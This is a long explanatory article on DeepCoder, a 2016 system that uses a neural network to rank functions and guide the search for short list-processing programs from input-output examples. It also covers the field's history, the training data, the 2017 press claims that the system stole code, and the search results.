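# DeepCoder and learned program synthesis: how machines learn to write programs, and what that means for programming

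## The task: finding a program from a few examples

DeepCoder is a system that writes short programs from examples of what they should do. Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge published it in November 2016. (A different system, a large language model trained on source code, was released under the same name in 2025.) DeepCoder belongs to program synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to generate programs automatically from descriptions of their behaviour. Work in this field goes back to the 1960s, and most of it did not use neural networks. DeepCoder uses an old technique from that work, searching through possible programs, and adds a neural network that estimates which ones to try first.

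Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, illustrate the task with a pair of lists. The input is

`[-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11]`

and the output is

`[-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]`

The system gets five such pairs, all from the same hidden program, and no explanation in words. The hidden program here has four steps:

| Step | What it does | List after the step |
|---|---|---|
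| FILTER (<0) | keeps the negative numbers | [-17, -3, -5, -9, -8] |
| MAP (*4) | multiplies each number by 4 | [-68, -12, -20, -36, -32] |
| SORT | puts them in ascending order | [-68, -36, -32, -20, -12] |
| REVERSE | turns the list around | [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68] |

A person can guess much of this from the two lists alone. Every number in the output is negative and four times some number in the input, and the numbers are in descending order. These cues don't prove which functions the program uses, but together they make FILTER, MAP and SORT much more likely than, say, a function that adds up the list.

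### Search and ranking

Inductive program synthesis, also called programming by example, is the task of producing a program whose behaviour matches given input-output examples. Given pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_M, y_M), the system must find a program P such that P(x_i) = y_i for every i. The examples are the specification, the general term for a description of what the program should do. A program only has to match the examples to meet this definition, but the user nearly always wants it to also work correctly on other inputs.

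Finding any program that fits the examples is the search problem. The system has to search a program space, the set of all programs it could return, and even DeepCoder's small language has on the order of 10¹⁰ programs of five steps. The computer can easily test a candidate by running it, but a failed test gives very little information about where to look next. Changing the `<0` in the program above to `>0` changes the output to [52, 44, 44, 24, 24, 16], which has no number in common with the right answer, although the program is only one symbol away from correct. Menon, Tamuz and colleagues (2013), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Programming by Example*, give this as the reason local search fails here. Local search keeps whichever small change brings the output closer to the target, and it gets stuck because a program can be nearly correct and still produce an output far from the target.

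The ranking problem is to decide which program to return when several fit all the examples. The input list above has exactly five negative numbers, so "take the five smallest numbers, multiply by 4, list them in descending order" fits that example as well as the real program. A second example with three negative numbers in its input would rule it out. Wrong programs that fit are even easier to find with text. Menon and colleagues point out that the shortest program that fits a single example may well be the one that ignores its input and prints the example's output.

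More examples help, but they do not always narrow the choice to one program. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes an exchange from an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract codes like 865-000-0000 from messy rows of text. An expert first proposed taking the twelve characters after the first "]", which failed on a row without a bracket. The next proposal was to find the first hyphen and take a fixed number of characters on either side of it, which failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and the user was satisfied. But a program that required digits in those places, or one that required the prefix 865, might have given the same results on every row the user had, and the three programs would then differ only on some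 future row.

DeepCoder returns source code, unlike the neural networks that several research groups were building around 2016 to behave like programs. Those networks could write to an external memory and repeat simple algorithmic patterns. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes the program in such a network as hidden inside a neural "controller" that selects each operation, so one can only learn what it does by watching it run on particular inputs. Source code can be read, debugged and changed. It also tends to work on inputs of any size, since a loop that works for ten items usually works for a thousand, whereas networks trained on short inputs often fail on long ones. These advantages apply to tasks like list processing, and Gaunt and colleagues grant that nobody should expect ordinary code to be a good way of, for example, classifying images.

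### From logical formulas to examples

Deductive synthesis, the oldest approach to program synthesis, starts not from examples but from a logical formula that states exactly which outputs are correct. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a review of the field, credit Cordell Green with first treating synthesis as theorem proving, in 1969. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, developed the idea into a framework. Their specifications state what conditions a result z must meet, but not how to find it. For sorting, z must be an ordered permutation of the input list. For the integer square root of n, z must be an integer with z² ≤ n < (z+1)².

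To get a method, the system tries to prove a theorem of this form:

*for every input a, if P(a) holds, then there is some z such that R(a, z) holds*

Here P describes the permitted inputs and R the relation that the output must satisfy. The proof must be constructive, meaning it shows how to find z and not merely that some z exists. Manna and Waldinger write the proof as a table with columns for the statements taken as true, the goals still to be proved, and the output, which is the piece of program built so far. When the proof is complete, the output column holds the finished program.

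A program obtained this way is correct for every permitted input, and the ranking problem mostly goes away, since any program that satisfies a complete specification will do. But Arnania and colleagues judge that writing a complete and unambiguous formula is often as hard as writing the code, and that fully automatic proof works only for very simple programs. Manna and Waldinger had no implementation when they wrote.

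Examples are much easier to supply, and researchers were trying them in the same decade. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw, 1975) described a program that inferred certain recursive functions in LISP, a language built around lists, from a single input-output pair. Two years later, Summers's *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* presented THESYS, which relied more on analysis than on trial and error. It derived the specific computation behind each example, then the conditions for choosing between cases, and then a recurrence relation, which defines each case in terms of a smaller one. Summers proved that certain recurrence relations correspond to certain forms of recursive program, and THESYS used this correspondence to construct the program.

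The approach reached a mass audience with FlashFill, a feature that shipped with Excel 2013. Microsoft Research's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* traces it to a woman who asked Gulwani how to merge columns of first and last names. He did not know, and when he looked for an answer he found hundreds of help topics. His method uses a small language for cutting up and joining text, with restricted loops and conditions. Users typically reached the program they wanted in one to four rounds of examples, and his prototype took less than a tenth of a second per round on average.

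FlashFill is fast because that language is narrow. It handles a spreadsheet line by line, so it can't do tasks such as removing duplicate lines. Menon and colleagues, including Gulwani, wanted a broader library of about 100 functions, so they needed a way to avoid trying every possible program.

Their answer was to learn from other tasks which functions to expect. Suppose the user gives a list of Oscar winners in which Tom Hanks appears twice, and next to it a list with each name once, followed by a count in parentheses. The input has duplicates and the output has none, which suggests a function that removes duplicates. The output has numbers and parentheses that the input lacks, which suggests counting and adding text. The researchers wrote about 100 such clues by hand. Each clue i looks at the example z and proposes some rules, where a rule is roughly one function or constant that might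 occur in the program. The system then gives each proposed rule r the probability

Pr(r | z) = exp(sum of θ_i over the clues i that propose r) / Z

where θ_i is a learned weight that reflects how reliable clue i has been, and Z makes the probabilities of competing rules add up to 1. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The system tries programs in order of decreasing probability and returns the first one that reproduces the example.

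Menon and colleagues learned the weights from 280 tasks, some made up and some adapted from Excel help forums, and tested on tasks held out from training. On the Oscar example, the search took 30 seconds without learned weights and half a second with them. Across the held-out tasks, with a limit of 16 seconds each, the weights sped up the search by a factor of almost 40. The baseline had the same clues but treated them as equally reliable, so the gain comes from the learning. The weights also reduced ranking errors, though by less. In some cases they slowed the search down. Menon and colleagues attributed this to functions that were rare in the training tasks, which is unsurprising with only 280 tasks.

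### Why gradient descent had disappointed

A more radical use of machine learning was to drop the search and find the program with the methods used to train neural networks. A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers into another and contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Training by gradient descent means repeatedly running the network on inputs with known answers, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. With a suitable measure of error, the network's outputs work as probabilities, so when it gives 0.9 to "this program uses SORT", that should be true about nine times in ten.

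Gradient descent changes quantities a little at a time, but a program is made of discrete choices, such as whether a step is FILTER or MAP. A *differentiable interpreter* therefore assigns probabilities to the options at each step, runs a blend of all of them, and compares the blended output with the desired one. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities. If they all settle near 0 or 1, picking the most probable option at each step gives an ordinary program.

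Gaunt and colleagues built TerpreT to find out how well this works. TerpreT is a language for stating a synthesis problem once and passing it to four solving methods: gradient descent, a method based on linear programming, and two constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They posed twelve tasks, among them adding binary numbers and changing every 0 on a tape to 1 and every 1 to 0. One of the constraint solvers, Sketch, solved all twelve within the four-hour limit. Gradient descent solved six, some of them on only a small fraction of its attempts. On the full adder, a small circuit that adds three bits, the other constraint solver needed about two seconds, while gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs. With five times as many training steps, 3 of 2,400 runs succeeded.

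The reason shows up in an even simpler puzzle. Arrange K bits in a ring, fix the first at 0, and require every bit to equal its neighbours. The answer is all zeros. Gradient descent starts each free bit at some probability of being 1, and it can get stuck with a block of ones among the zeros and a bit at probability 0.5 at each end of the block. Each of these end bits has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. Moving it towards 0 improves the match with one neighbour exactly as fast as it worsens the match with the other, so its gradient is zero and the process stops. Gaunt and colleagues prove that the number of these dead ends grows exponentially with K, to at least 2^((K−1)/2). The dead ends also occur in practice. Plain gradient descent solved every run with 4 bits, 14% of runs with 16 bits, and none with 32. Heuristics such as adding noise solved many of the mid-sized cases but none with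 128 bits.

This is strong evidence against one way of using gradient descent, on small problems where the only difficulty is search, but it doesn't rule out the approach. Giving the solver more circuit parts than it needed made success more likely, and an earlier system with a neural controller had reportedly solved problems that TerpreT's version could not. Gaunt and colleagues could not fully explain this discrepancy. Balog and colleagues identify another defect that better optimisation would not fix. A differentiable interpreter starts each problem from scratch, so solving earlier problems doesn't help it solve the next one.

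### DeepCoder's two ideas and four parts

Three of DeepCoder's five authors had worked on TerpreT, whose report ended by recommending that researchers turn program synthesis into "more of a pattern-matching and big-data problem". DeepCoder follows that advice. Its two ideas are to learn across many tasks, so that experience with old problems speeds up solving new ones, and to have the neural network guide a search instead of replacing it.

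Menon and colleagues had already done both on a small scale, and Balog and colleagues say that the main difference is the scale. A set of 280 tasks can support only a simple model with hand-written clues. DeepCoder generates its own training tasks, potentially by the million, which is enough for a neural network to work out the clues for itself. The general recipe, which Balog and colleagues call Learning Inductive Program Synthesis, has four parts:

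1. **A language.** The designers choose a domain-specific language, a small programming language limited to one kind of task. It has to express the programs people want and little else. They also choose attributes, the properties of a program that the model will predict. In DeepCoder an attribute is whether a given function, such as SORT, occurs in the program.
2. **Data.** A generator produces programs in that language together with matching inputs and outputs. The attributes come for free, since the generator can read them off the source code.
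3. **A model.** A neural network takes a set of examples E and returns q(a | E), a probability distribution over the attributes a.
4. **A search.** An ordinary search procedure goes through the program space in an order that follows those probabilities, and tests each candidate against the examples.

A good attribute is one that the network can predict from the examples and that greatly narrows the search once it is known. These two requirements conflict. At one extreme, the attribute could be the entire program, which would leave nothing to search for but would require the network to get everything right at once. Balog and colleagues got better results by having the network predict only which functions appear in the program. This also makes mistakes less harmful. If the network gives SORT a low probability in the example at the start of this section, the search tries SORT later than it should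 and may run out of time, but it still will not return a program that fails any of the five examples.

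## Choosing the language and making the training programs

DeepCoder's language has 34 functions that work on whole numbers or lists of whole numbers. Balog and colleagues modelled it loosely on database query languages such as SQL, in which a user chains a few powerful operations instead of spelling out every small step. Each line of a program applies one function to the inputs or to the results of earlier lines, and the result of the last line is the output.

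Ten of the functions, called first-order, work on their own. Five higher-order functions also need one of the language's 19 lambdas, which are small functions that they apply to the numbers. For example, MAP (*4) combines MAP with the lambda (*4).

| Kind | Functions |
|---|---|
| First-order (10) | HEAD, LAST and ACCESS pick out one element; TAKE and DROP keep or remove the first n; MINIMUM, MAXIMUM and SUM; SORT and REVERSE |
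| Higher-order (5) | MAP changes every element; FILTER keeps the elements that pass a test; COUNT counts them; ZIPWITH combines two lists element by element; SCANL1 combines each element with the result so far, as in a running total |
| Lambdas for MAP (10) | add 1, subtract 1, multiply by 2, 3, 4 or −1, divide by 2, 3 or 4, square |
| Lambdas for FILTER and COUNT (4) | positive, negative, even, odd |
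| Lambdas for ZIPWITH and SCANL1 (5) | add, subtract, multiply, take the smaller, take the larger |

To show what the language can do, Balog and colleagues wrote nine programs inspired by the easiest problems on programming competition websites. In one problem, a shop is selling paintings and you want to buy one for each of your k friends as cheaply as possible. With two friends and prices of [3, 5, 4, 7, 5], the program runs like this:

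| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| SORT the prices | [3, 4, 5, 5, 7] |
| TAKE the first k | [3, 4] |
| SUM | 7 |

DeepCoder gets only the numbers, not the story about the shop.

The language has no explicit loops or if-statements, but many of its functions loop or make decisions internally, so short programs can do more than their length suggests. In another of the nine problems, a gardener wants to trim a row of trees so that none is taller than the one to its left, and the program must calculate how many centimetres to trim in total. For heights of [8, 5, 7, 2, 5], SCANL1 MIN gives the lowest height so far at each tree, [8, 5, 5, 2, 2]. ZIPWITH (-) subtracts these from the original heights to get [0, 0, 2, 0, 3], FILTER (>0) keeps [2, 3], and SUM returns 5. Most programmers would write this as a loop with a comparison inside it.

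### Why the language is so small

A richer language can express more tasks, but it also has more programs to search through. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off ten years after DeepCoder. In DeepCoder's language, a line can contain any of 38 instructions, counting each permitted pairing of a higher-order function with a lambda. Five lines therefore allow 38⁵ combinations of instructions, or about 79 million. Including the choice of which earlier results each line works on raises the number of possible programs to the order of 10¹⁰. There are about 2 million possible programs with three lines and about a thousand with two.

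Balog and colleagues' depth-first search tests about 3 million programs a second, so it could try every three-line program in under a second but would need about an hour for the five-line ones. If the language had twice as many instructions, there would be at least 32 times as many five-line programs, and trying them all would take more than a day.

The functions also have to make good attributes. Predicting a function that nearly every program uses doesn't narrow the search, and a very rare one gives the network too few cases to learn from. Leaving out if statements also helps with the ranking problem, because a program with branches can handle each example as a special case, so many more wrong programs would fit the examples.

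DeepCoder's language is too limited for most programming tasks. Balog and colleagues write that DeepCoder can't solve competition problems that need dynamic programming or search. Dynamic programming means building up an answer from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. For example, to find the fewest coins that make up 63 cents, a program can first work out the fewest for 1 cent, then for 2 cents, and so on. Balog and colleagues write that the language would need more functions and more flexible constructs, such as loops, to handle such problems.

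Even simple tasks can be awkward in this language. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) points out that it has no constants apart from those built into the lambdas, so every other value has to come from the inputs. The painting program can take the first k prices because k is an input, but it can't directly take the first three. Multiplying a list by 5 takes two lines, one to multiply it by 4 and one to add the original list. Lily Sun of Microsoft Research Asia described the language as greatly simplified and wrote that general programming languages were still too hard for DeepCoder.

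A small language has been very convenient for research, though. Zenkner and colleagues still used DeepCoder's language as a test in August 2026, along with Lambdabeam, an extension that adds an if function and lets the system build its own lambdas. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a later set of DeepCoder tasks as a standard testbed.

### Generating programs and examples

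Balog and colleagues had just invented the language, so there were no existing programs in it and they had to generate their training tasks. Their software goes through the possible programs up to a given length and discards those with obvious defects, such as having a line that doesn't affect the output or doing the same thing as a shorter program. For example, a program that sorts a list and then takes its minimum is discarded because taking the minimum directly gives the same answer.

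The gardener's program above has this defect because its FILTER line is unnecessary. No tree is shorter than the lowest tree so far, so the differences are never negative. FILTER therefore removes only zeros, which doesn't change the sum. The generator should reject this program, although Balog and colleagues present it as an example.

Proving that two programs always behave alike is hard. The generator can instead run both on several inputs, random or carefully chosen, and treat them as equivalent if their outputs always match. This can discard programs that aren't duplicates, because two programs that differ only on unusual inputs will look the same.

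Next, each program needs inputs. DeepCoder works with integers from −256 to 255, and many inputs would produce results outside that range. Squaring 200, for example, gives 40,000. The generator therefore starts with the permitted range for the output and works backwards through the program. If the last line is MAP (*4), its input must lie between −64 and 63, so the output of the line before must stay within that range. The generator continues this way up to the program's inputs. If an input has no permitted values left, the generator discards the program. Otherwise, it picks random inputs from the permitted values and runs the program on them to get the outputs. Five input-output pairs, labelled with the functions in the program, make one task.

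Finding a program that fits a set of examples is hard, but running a program is enough to produce examples from it, so the supply of labelled tasks is practically unlimited. A single program can also supply many tasks. In *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 300,000 examples from three-line programs and varied how many different programs the examples came from. Accuracy on new programs changed little, even when the examples came from only 1% of the possible programs.

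Working backwards has a flaw, which Clymo and colleagues illustrate with a program that keeps the odd numbers in a list, adds 1 to each, and then computes the running product. For a list of five numbers, the product is sure to stay in range only if each factor is between −3 and 3, since 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁵ is 1,024. The generator therefore limits the inputs to between −4 and 2, which is much too strict. Even numbers could be any size, because the program drops them at once. And if the list contains −1, adding 1 turns it into 0, so the running product stays at 0 from there on and any later number would be harmless. The only odd numbers within the generator's limits are −3, −1 and 1, so the network would be trained on this program with only a very peculiar set of lists.

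### How generated tasks differ from real ones

Nobody chose the training programs for their usefulness or the examples for how well they explained the programs. Balog and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, their five examples, which contain integers up to 256 in magnitude, are probably more informative than the ones people would write, which tend to use small numbers. If an example turns 2 into 4, the program might double the number, square it, or add 1 twice, whereas squaring is by far the most likely explanation for an example that turns 13 into 169.

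Suh and Timen measured how much this matters in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020). They used PCCoder, a successor to DeepCoder that works with the same language. Zohar and Wolf introduced it in *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018). The few handwritten examples for this language mostly contained small positive integers, so Suh and Timen made a test set using only the numbers 1 to 10. They also tested PCCoder on inputs from a different random generator, which favours numbers close to zero. The table gives the share of five-line tasks solved.

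| Training data | DeepCoder-style inputs | Other generator's inputs | Integers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder's method | 94.6% | 18.8% | 60.4% |
| Suh and Timen's method | 94.0% | 89.0% | 70.0% |

The drop in the first row evidently occurred because the network had learned patterns that hold for one kind of data and mislead the search on another. Ambiguous examples don't explain the drop. Ambiguity should make a task easier, because any program that fits the examples counts as a solution. Suh and Timen then searched for the inputs on which PCCoder did worst, and found a mixture (lists of 16 to 19 integers from −43 to 58) on which it solved only 6% of tasks.

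Suh and Timen's own method, in the second row, repeats that search many times during training and adds tasks of the kind the current network handles worst. This nearly closes the gap on the other generator's inputs, so most of that gap came from the training data. The method helps much less when the inputs are lists of integers from 1 to 10. They suspect that such lists are hard whatever the training data, because a few small numbers are valid inputs for so many programs that they provide little information about which program is wanted. If so, better training data can only partly improve results on these lists, which are the kind of examples users are likely to type in.

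DeepCoder-style data also contains a fair number of example sets that fit more than one short program. For 15% of sets of five generated examples, Clymo and colleagues found a different program, no longer than the original, that also fitted. With only five lists, the largest number is fairly often in the same position in all of them. If it is always third, MAXIMUM and "take the third element" give the same answers. Using a constraint solver to pick more varied inputs reduced the figure to 4%.

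The same weakness appears in other languages. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, studied Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. A network trained on random Karel programs solved 73.5% of the standard test tasks. When Shin and colleagues kept the same programs but drew new grids with a more even mix of sizes, walls and objects, the network solved 27.9%. It also solved only 16% of tasks that needed a single instruction. These should be the easiest tasks, but every training program had at least two actions, including at least one that moved the robot.

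Generated data is still useful for training. Every network that Clymo and colleagues trained ranked functions better than a fixed ordering by frequency, even on data from an unfamiliar generator. Retraining on more evenly spread grids raised the Karel network's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of a dozen difficult test sets. The most encouraging results are on spreadsheet tasks like those FlashFill handles. In 2016, a network that Parisotto and colleagues trained on generated data solved 97% of generated tasks but only 38% of 238 real ones. A year later, Devlin and colleagues reached 92% on the same real tasks with a better network, still trained on generated data. However, the evidence casts doubt on any score measured on tasks from the same generator as the training data, including DeepCoder's main results. For some later systems, researchers got the training tasks from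 a language model instead, hoping that these would look more like what people want.

### The story that DeepCoder stole code

In February 2017, three months after the paper came out, news sites around the world reported that DeepCoder wrote programs by copying other people's code. The source seems to have been a *New Scientist* article by Matt Reynolds. Slashdot's *Microsoft Research Developing An AI To Put Coders Out of a Job* (2017) quotes the article's description of program synthesis as "piecing together lines of code taken from existing software".

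The coverage became less accurate as it spread. On 22 February, SiliconANGLE's *New AI shows even programmers are not safe from automation* (2017) reported that DeepCoder worked by cutting and pasting code. It also credited the system to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), probably because *New Scientist* had quoted an MIT professor, Armando Solar-Lezama, whose work the DeepCoder paper cites. The next day, The Next Web's *Microsoft's new AI sucks at coding* (2017) compared DeepCoder to someone who pastes in answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Boing Boing's *AI learns to write code the old-fashioned way* called it stealing, and Williams, in *Microsoft DeepCoder AI Produces Its Own Code By Ripping Off Existing Software*, imagined such a system replacing insecure lines in one application with good code from others.

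The Armenian news site PanARMENIAN had picked up the story by 28 February. Its article, *AI learns to write its own code by stealing from other programs* (2017), credits *Wired*, which had drawn on *New Scientist*. The article includes a garbled quotation from the paper about searching for a program after observing inputs and outputs. In the original, the subject of that sentence is gradient descent, and Balog and colleagues are describing the rival approach that they go on to argue against.

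In *Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity collected these headlines and tried to work out what had gone wrong. He thinks it began with reasonable simplifications. Explaining that a program combines 34 functions from a special-purpose language takes a while, so a journalist writes that it pieces together lines of existing code. "Piecing together" then becomes "copy and paste", then "stealing", and finally "stealing from Stack Overflow", while qualifications such as the limit of five lines drop out. Merity is rather generous to call the first step reasonable, because the claim about existing code was already false. If it had been true, "copying" would have been a fair summary.

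Balog and colleagues had no existing software to copy from. They wrote the 34 functions themselves, and a generator produced the training programs by going through the possible combinations. When DeepCoder gets a new task, it builds candidate programs from the 34 functions and runs them, rather than looking up a training program. Retrieving a stored program would not have solved the test tasks, because the test programs behaved differently from every program used in training.

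Marc Brockschmidt, one of the paper's authors, made the same point in an interview for Nextgov's *Microsoft's AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It*, explaining that the system searches all programs below a certain length in its language. The article, itself a correction, also contains mistakes. According to the article, DeepCoder predicts the order of the pieces of code and learns a little more each time it solves a problem, but the network predicts only which functions occur, and its training ends before the search begins.

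The researchers' own wording may have added to the confusion. In *Software Synthesis Learns By Example*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of computing's main professional society, Alexander Gaunt said that the system "learns from the programs it sees". This is true, but a reader would naturally assume that people had written those programs. The article quotes Brockschmidt explaining that the team had enumerated them, but the summary at the top describes DeepCoder as searching "a database of code snippets".

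Brockschmidt said the team enumerated programs because it did not have a large enough collection of suitable existing ones. Nextgov reported that the researchers would have loved DeepCoder to search public repositories of human-written code one day. The large language models that now write most generated code do learn from such repositories, and they sometimes reproduce passages from them.

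## Predicting the functions and searching for the program

DeepCoder's neural network takes the five examples and returns 34 probabilities, one for each function and lambda in the language. It runs once per task, before the search begins.

### How the network reads the examples

The network takes an input of fixed size, but the lists in the examples vary in length, so Balog and colleagues pad every list to 20 places with a special NULL value. In the opening example, the input has 12 numbers and gets 8 NULLs, and the output has 5 numbers and gets 15.

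Each whole number from −256 to 255 then becomes an *embedding*, a row of 20 numbers that training adjusts. At first the network has no information about arithmetic, so even 4 and 5 have unrelated rows. To see the effect of training, Balog and colleagues plotted all the integers using an early version of the network that had only two numbers per row and was trained on one-line programs. The integers were arranged by size, by sign and by whether they were odd or even, presumably because the training programs included filters for positive, negative, even and odd numbers, which are hard to recognise without those distinctions.

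Two more numbers mark whether a value is a list or a single integer, so each input or output becomes 20 × 20 + 2 = 402 numbers. The network joins the numbers for one example's inputs and output end to end and passes them through three hidden layers of 256 units each. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training determines what each unit responds to. It might, for example, produce a unit that is close to 1 when the output is in descending order.

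The network does this separately for each of the five examples and then averages the results, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Averaging also suits the task because a unit that responds to descending order will average close to 1 only if all five outputs are in descending order, which is much better evidence of sorting than one such output.

Finally, the network computes 34 weighted sums of the 256 averages and turns each sum into a probability. For a task with one input list, the whole network has roughly 360,000 weights, which is very small for a neural network. Balog and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, which reads a list one number at a time and so doesn't need a maximum length. It did about as well but was harder to train.

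Training minimises a measure of error called cross-entropy. If a function occurs in the program and the network gave it probability p, the error is −log p. If the function doesn't occur, the error is −log(1 − p). For a function that does occur, a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore produce large errors, and the average error is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The 34 numbers are *marginal* probabilities, meaning that each is the probability that one function occurs, whatever else the program contains.

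### What the network confuses

To find out which functions the network confuses, Balog and colleagues took the test programs that contain one function but not another and averaged the probability the network gave to the missing function. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, but some patterns stand out.

The network has trouble telling apart HEAD, LAST, ACCESS, MINIMUM and MAXIMUM, which each pick one element from a list and sometimes return the same number. On the input list of the opening example, HEAD and MINIMUM both return −17. The other examples will usually distinguish the functions, but the network can use them only if it compares the output with particular positions in the list. This is even harder when earlier lines of the program have filtered or changed the list, because the network isn't given the intermediate results.

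The network also confuses adding with subtracting, (+1) with (−1), and dividing by 2 with dividing by 3 or 4. The generated lists contain both positive and negative numbers, so adding two lists gives much the same spread of values as subtracting one from the other, and the network would have to check the arithmetic to tell them apart. Adding 1 and subtracting 1 both turn odd numbers into even ones and barely change their size. All three divisions shrink the numbers.

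When a program squares numbers, the network often gives a high probability to multiplication as well. Balog and colleagues suggest that this is because both can produce large values. Predicting multiplication isn't always a mistake, since ZIPWITH (*) applied to a list and itself squares every element, just as MAP (**2) does. The training label, however, records only the functions the generator happened to use.

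The network gives some common functions, including FILTER and ZIPWITH, raised probabilities whatever the program is. The cross-entropy loss encourages this because, when the examples give little evidence about a function, the best guess at its probability is its overall frequency.

### Searching in order of probability

DeepCoder's simplest search is depth-first search. It chooses an instruction for the first line, tries every way of completing the program, and only then moves on to another first line. It stores the results of the lines so far on all five inputs, so it doesn't have to rerun those lines for every program that begins with them. The network's probabilities determine which instructions it tries first. An instruction such as MAP (*4) gets the lower of the probabilities for MAP and (*4), since a program can't contain the instruction without both parts.

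Depth-first search is slow to recover from a bad first choice. Trying all five-line programs takes about an hour and there are 38 possible instructions, so each wrong first instruction wastes about a minute and a half on average. The search spends much of that time on improbable functions, because it tries every function in the later lines before it reconsiders the first line.

Sort and add avoids this by leaving out the improbable functions. It sorts the functions by probability and runs a depth-first search that can use only those in an *active set*, which starts with just the most probable one. If the search fails, it adds the next function, or the next few, to the set and starts again.

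Balog and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that a search for T-line programs with C active functions takes time proportional to C^T. The opening program has four lines and uses six of the 34 functions, namely FILTER, (<0), MAP, (*4), SORT and REVERSE. If the search adds one function at a time, the total depends on where the last of these six comes in the ranking:

| Rank of the last function needed | Cost in units |
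|---|---|
| 6th (a perfect ranking) | 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + 6⁴ = 2,275 |
| 11th | 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + 11⁴ = 39,974 |
| 34th | 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + 34⁴ = 9,768,353 |
| No ranking, all 34 functions at once | 34⁴ = 1,336,336 |

A perfect ranking cuts the computation needed for the search by a factor of almost 600 compared with using the full set. If the network gets five functions right and puts the sixth in 11th place, the factor is still 33. But if one needed function comes last, sort and add takes seven times as much computation as searching the full set once, because it repeats the earlier searches each time it restarts.

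These figures are only a rough guide. A lambda does nothing by itself, so the six functions make four complete instructions, and the search also has to choose which earlier results each line works on. The extra work caused by restarting depends on how many functions the search adds each time. In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) reimplemented sort and add and found that this number was crucial for performance and very hard to choose.

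Balog and colleagues also used DeepCoder to guide two existing synthesis tools. Sketch, the constraint solver that did best in the TerpreT experiments, fills in gaps in an incomplete program. They gave it a program in which the function and arguments of every line were gaps, and required the result to match the examples. λ² (lambda squared) builds small list-processing programs from a library of functions, and uses logical deduction to rule out some candidates without running them. For both tools, sort and add determines which functions they may use. With a given set of functions, λ² kept searching but never solved a task after about five seconds, so they stopped it after six seconds and gave it a larger set.

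### Why separate probabilities can be enough

The 34 probabilities don't show which functions are likely to appear together. Suppose either HEAD or MINIMUM would explain the examples, but the program almost certainly uses only one. The network can give each a probability of 0.5, but those numbers can't show that the program is unlikely to use both. One might expect this to make the search less efficient.

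Balog and colleagues' Lemma 1 is a partial answer. It states that adding functions in order of their true marginal probabilities minimizes an upper bound on the expected running time of sort and add. The argument starts with the rank of the last needed function, since the running time depends on it. That rank equals the number of needed functions plus the number of unneeded ones ranked before it. Only the second number depends on the ranking.

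They then bound the number of unneeded functions with the *rank loss*, which counts the pairs in which an unneeded function ranks above a needed one. In their example, a program needs the functions ranked 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 7th and 11th. Two unneeded functions rank above the 7th and five rank above the 11th, so the rank loss is 7. The rank loss is never smaller than the number of unneeded functions added, here five, so keeping it low also limits the running time.

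The rank loss is useful because it compares functions in pairs, and in each comparison the probability that the program needs both functions cancels out. Suppose the program needs SORT with probability 0.7, SUM with probability 0.2, and both with probability 0.1. Ranking SUM above SORT is a mistake when the program needs SORT but not SUM, which has probability 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Ranking SORT above SUM is a mistake with probability 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Both calculations subtract the same 0.1, so SORT should come first however often the two occur together. Applying this to every pair ranks the functions by their marginal probabilities.

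However, the order that minimises the bound doesn't always minimise the running time. Suppose 52% of the programs that could explain some examples need functions A and B, and the other 48% need only C. Ordering by marginal probability puts A and B first, which gives an average running time of 55.9 units for four-line programs. Putting C first would reduce that to 51.4. The bound is also very loose. Running time grows with the T-th power of the rank loss, and the order with the lowest average rank loss may not have the lowest average T-th power, so the lemma holds only with a cruder bound, proportional to the rank loss itself.

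The lemma also assumes that the probabilities are correct, that the program's length is known, and that every function adds equally to the search time. So it doesn't guarantee that DeepCoder will be fast, but it makes the success of such simple predictions with sort and add less surprising.

### How much the predictions helped

In their first experiment, Balog and colleagues trained the network on three-line programs and tested it on 500 others that behaved differently. They measured how long each search took to find any program that fitted the five examples. They also ran the same searches with a fixed ranking of functions, based on how often each one occurs in the generated programs. The difference in search time shows how much the network's predictions from the examples helped.

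The table gives the time limit needed to solve a given share of the tasks, first without the network and then with it.

| Search | 20% of tasks | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 41 → 2.7 ms | 126 → 33 ms | 314 → 110 ms |
| Sort and add | 80 → 1.3 ms | 335 → 6.1 ms | 861 → 27 ms |
| λ² | 18.9 → 0.23 s | 49.6 → 0.52 s | 84.2 → 13.5 s |
| Sketch | over 1,000 → 2.13 s | over 1,000 → 455 s | not reported |

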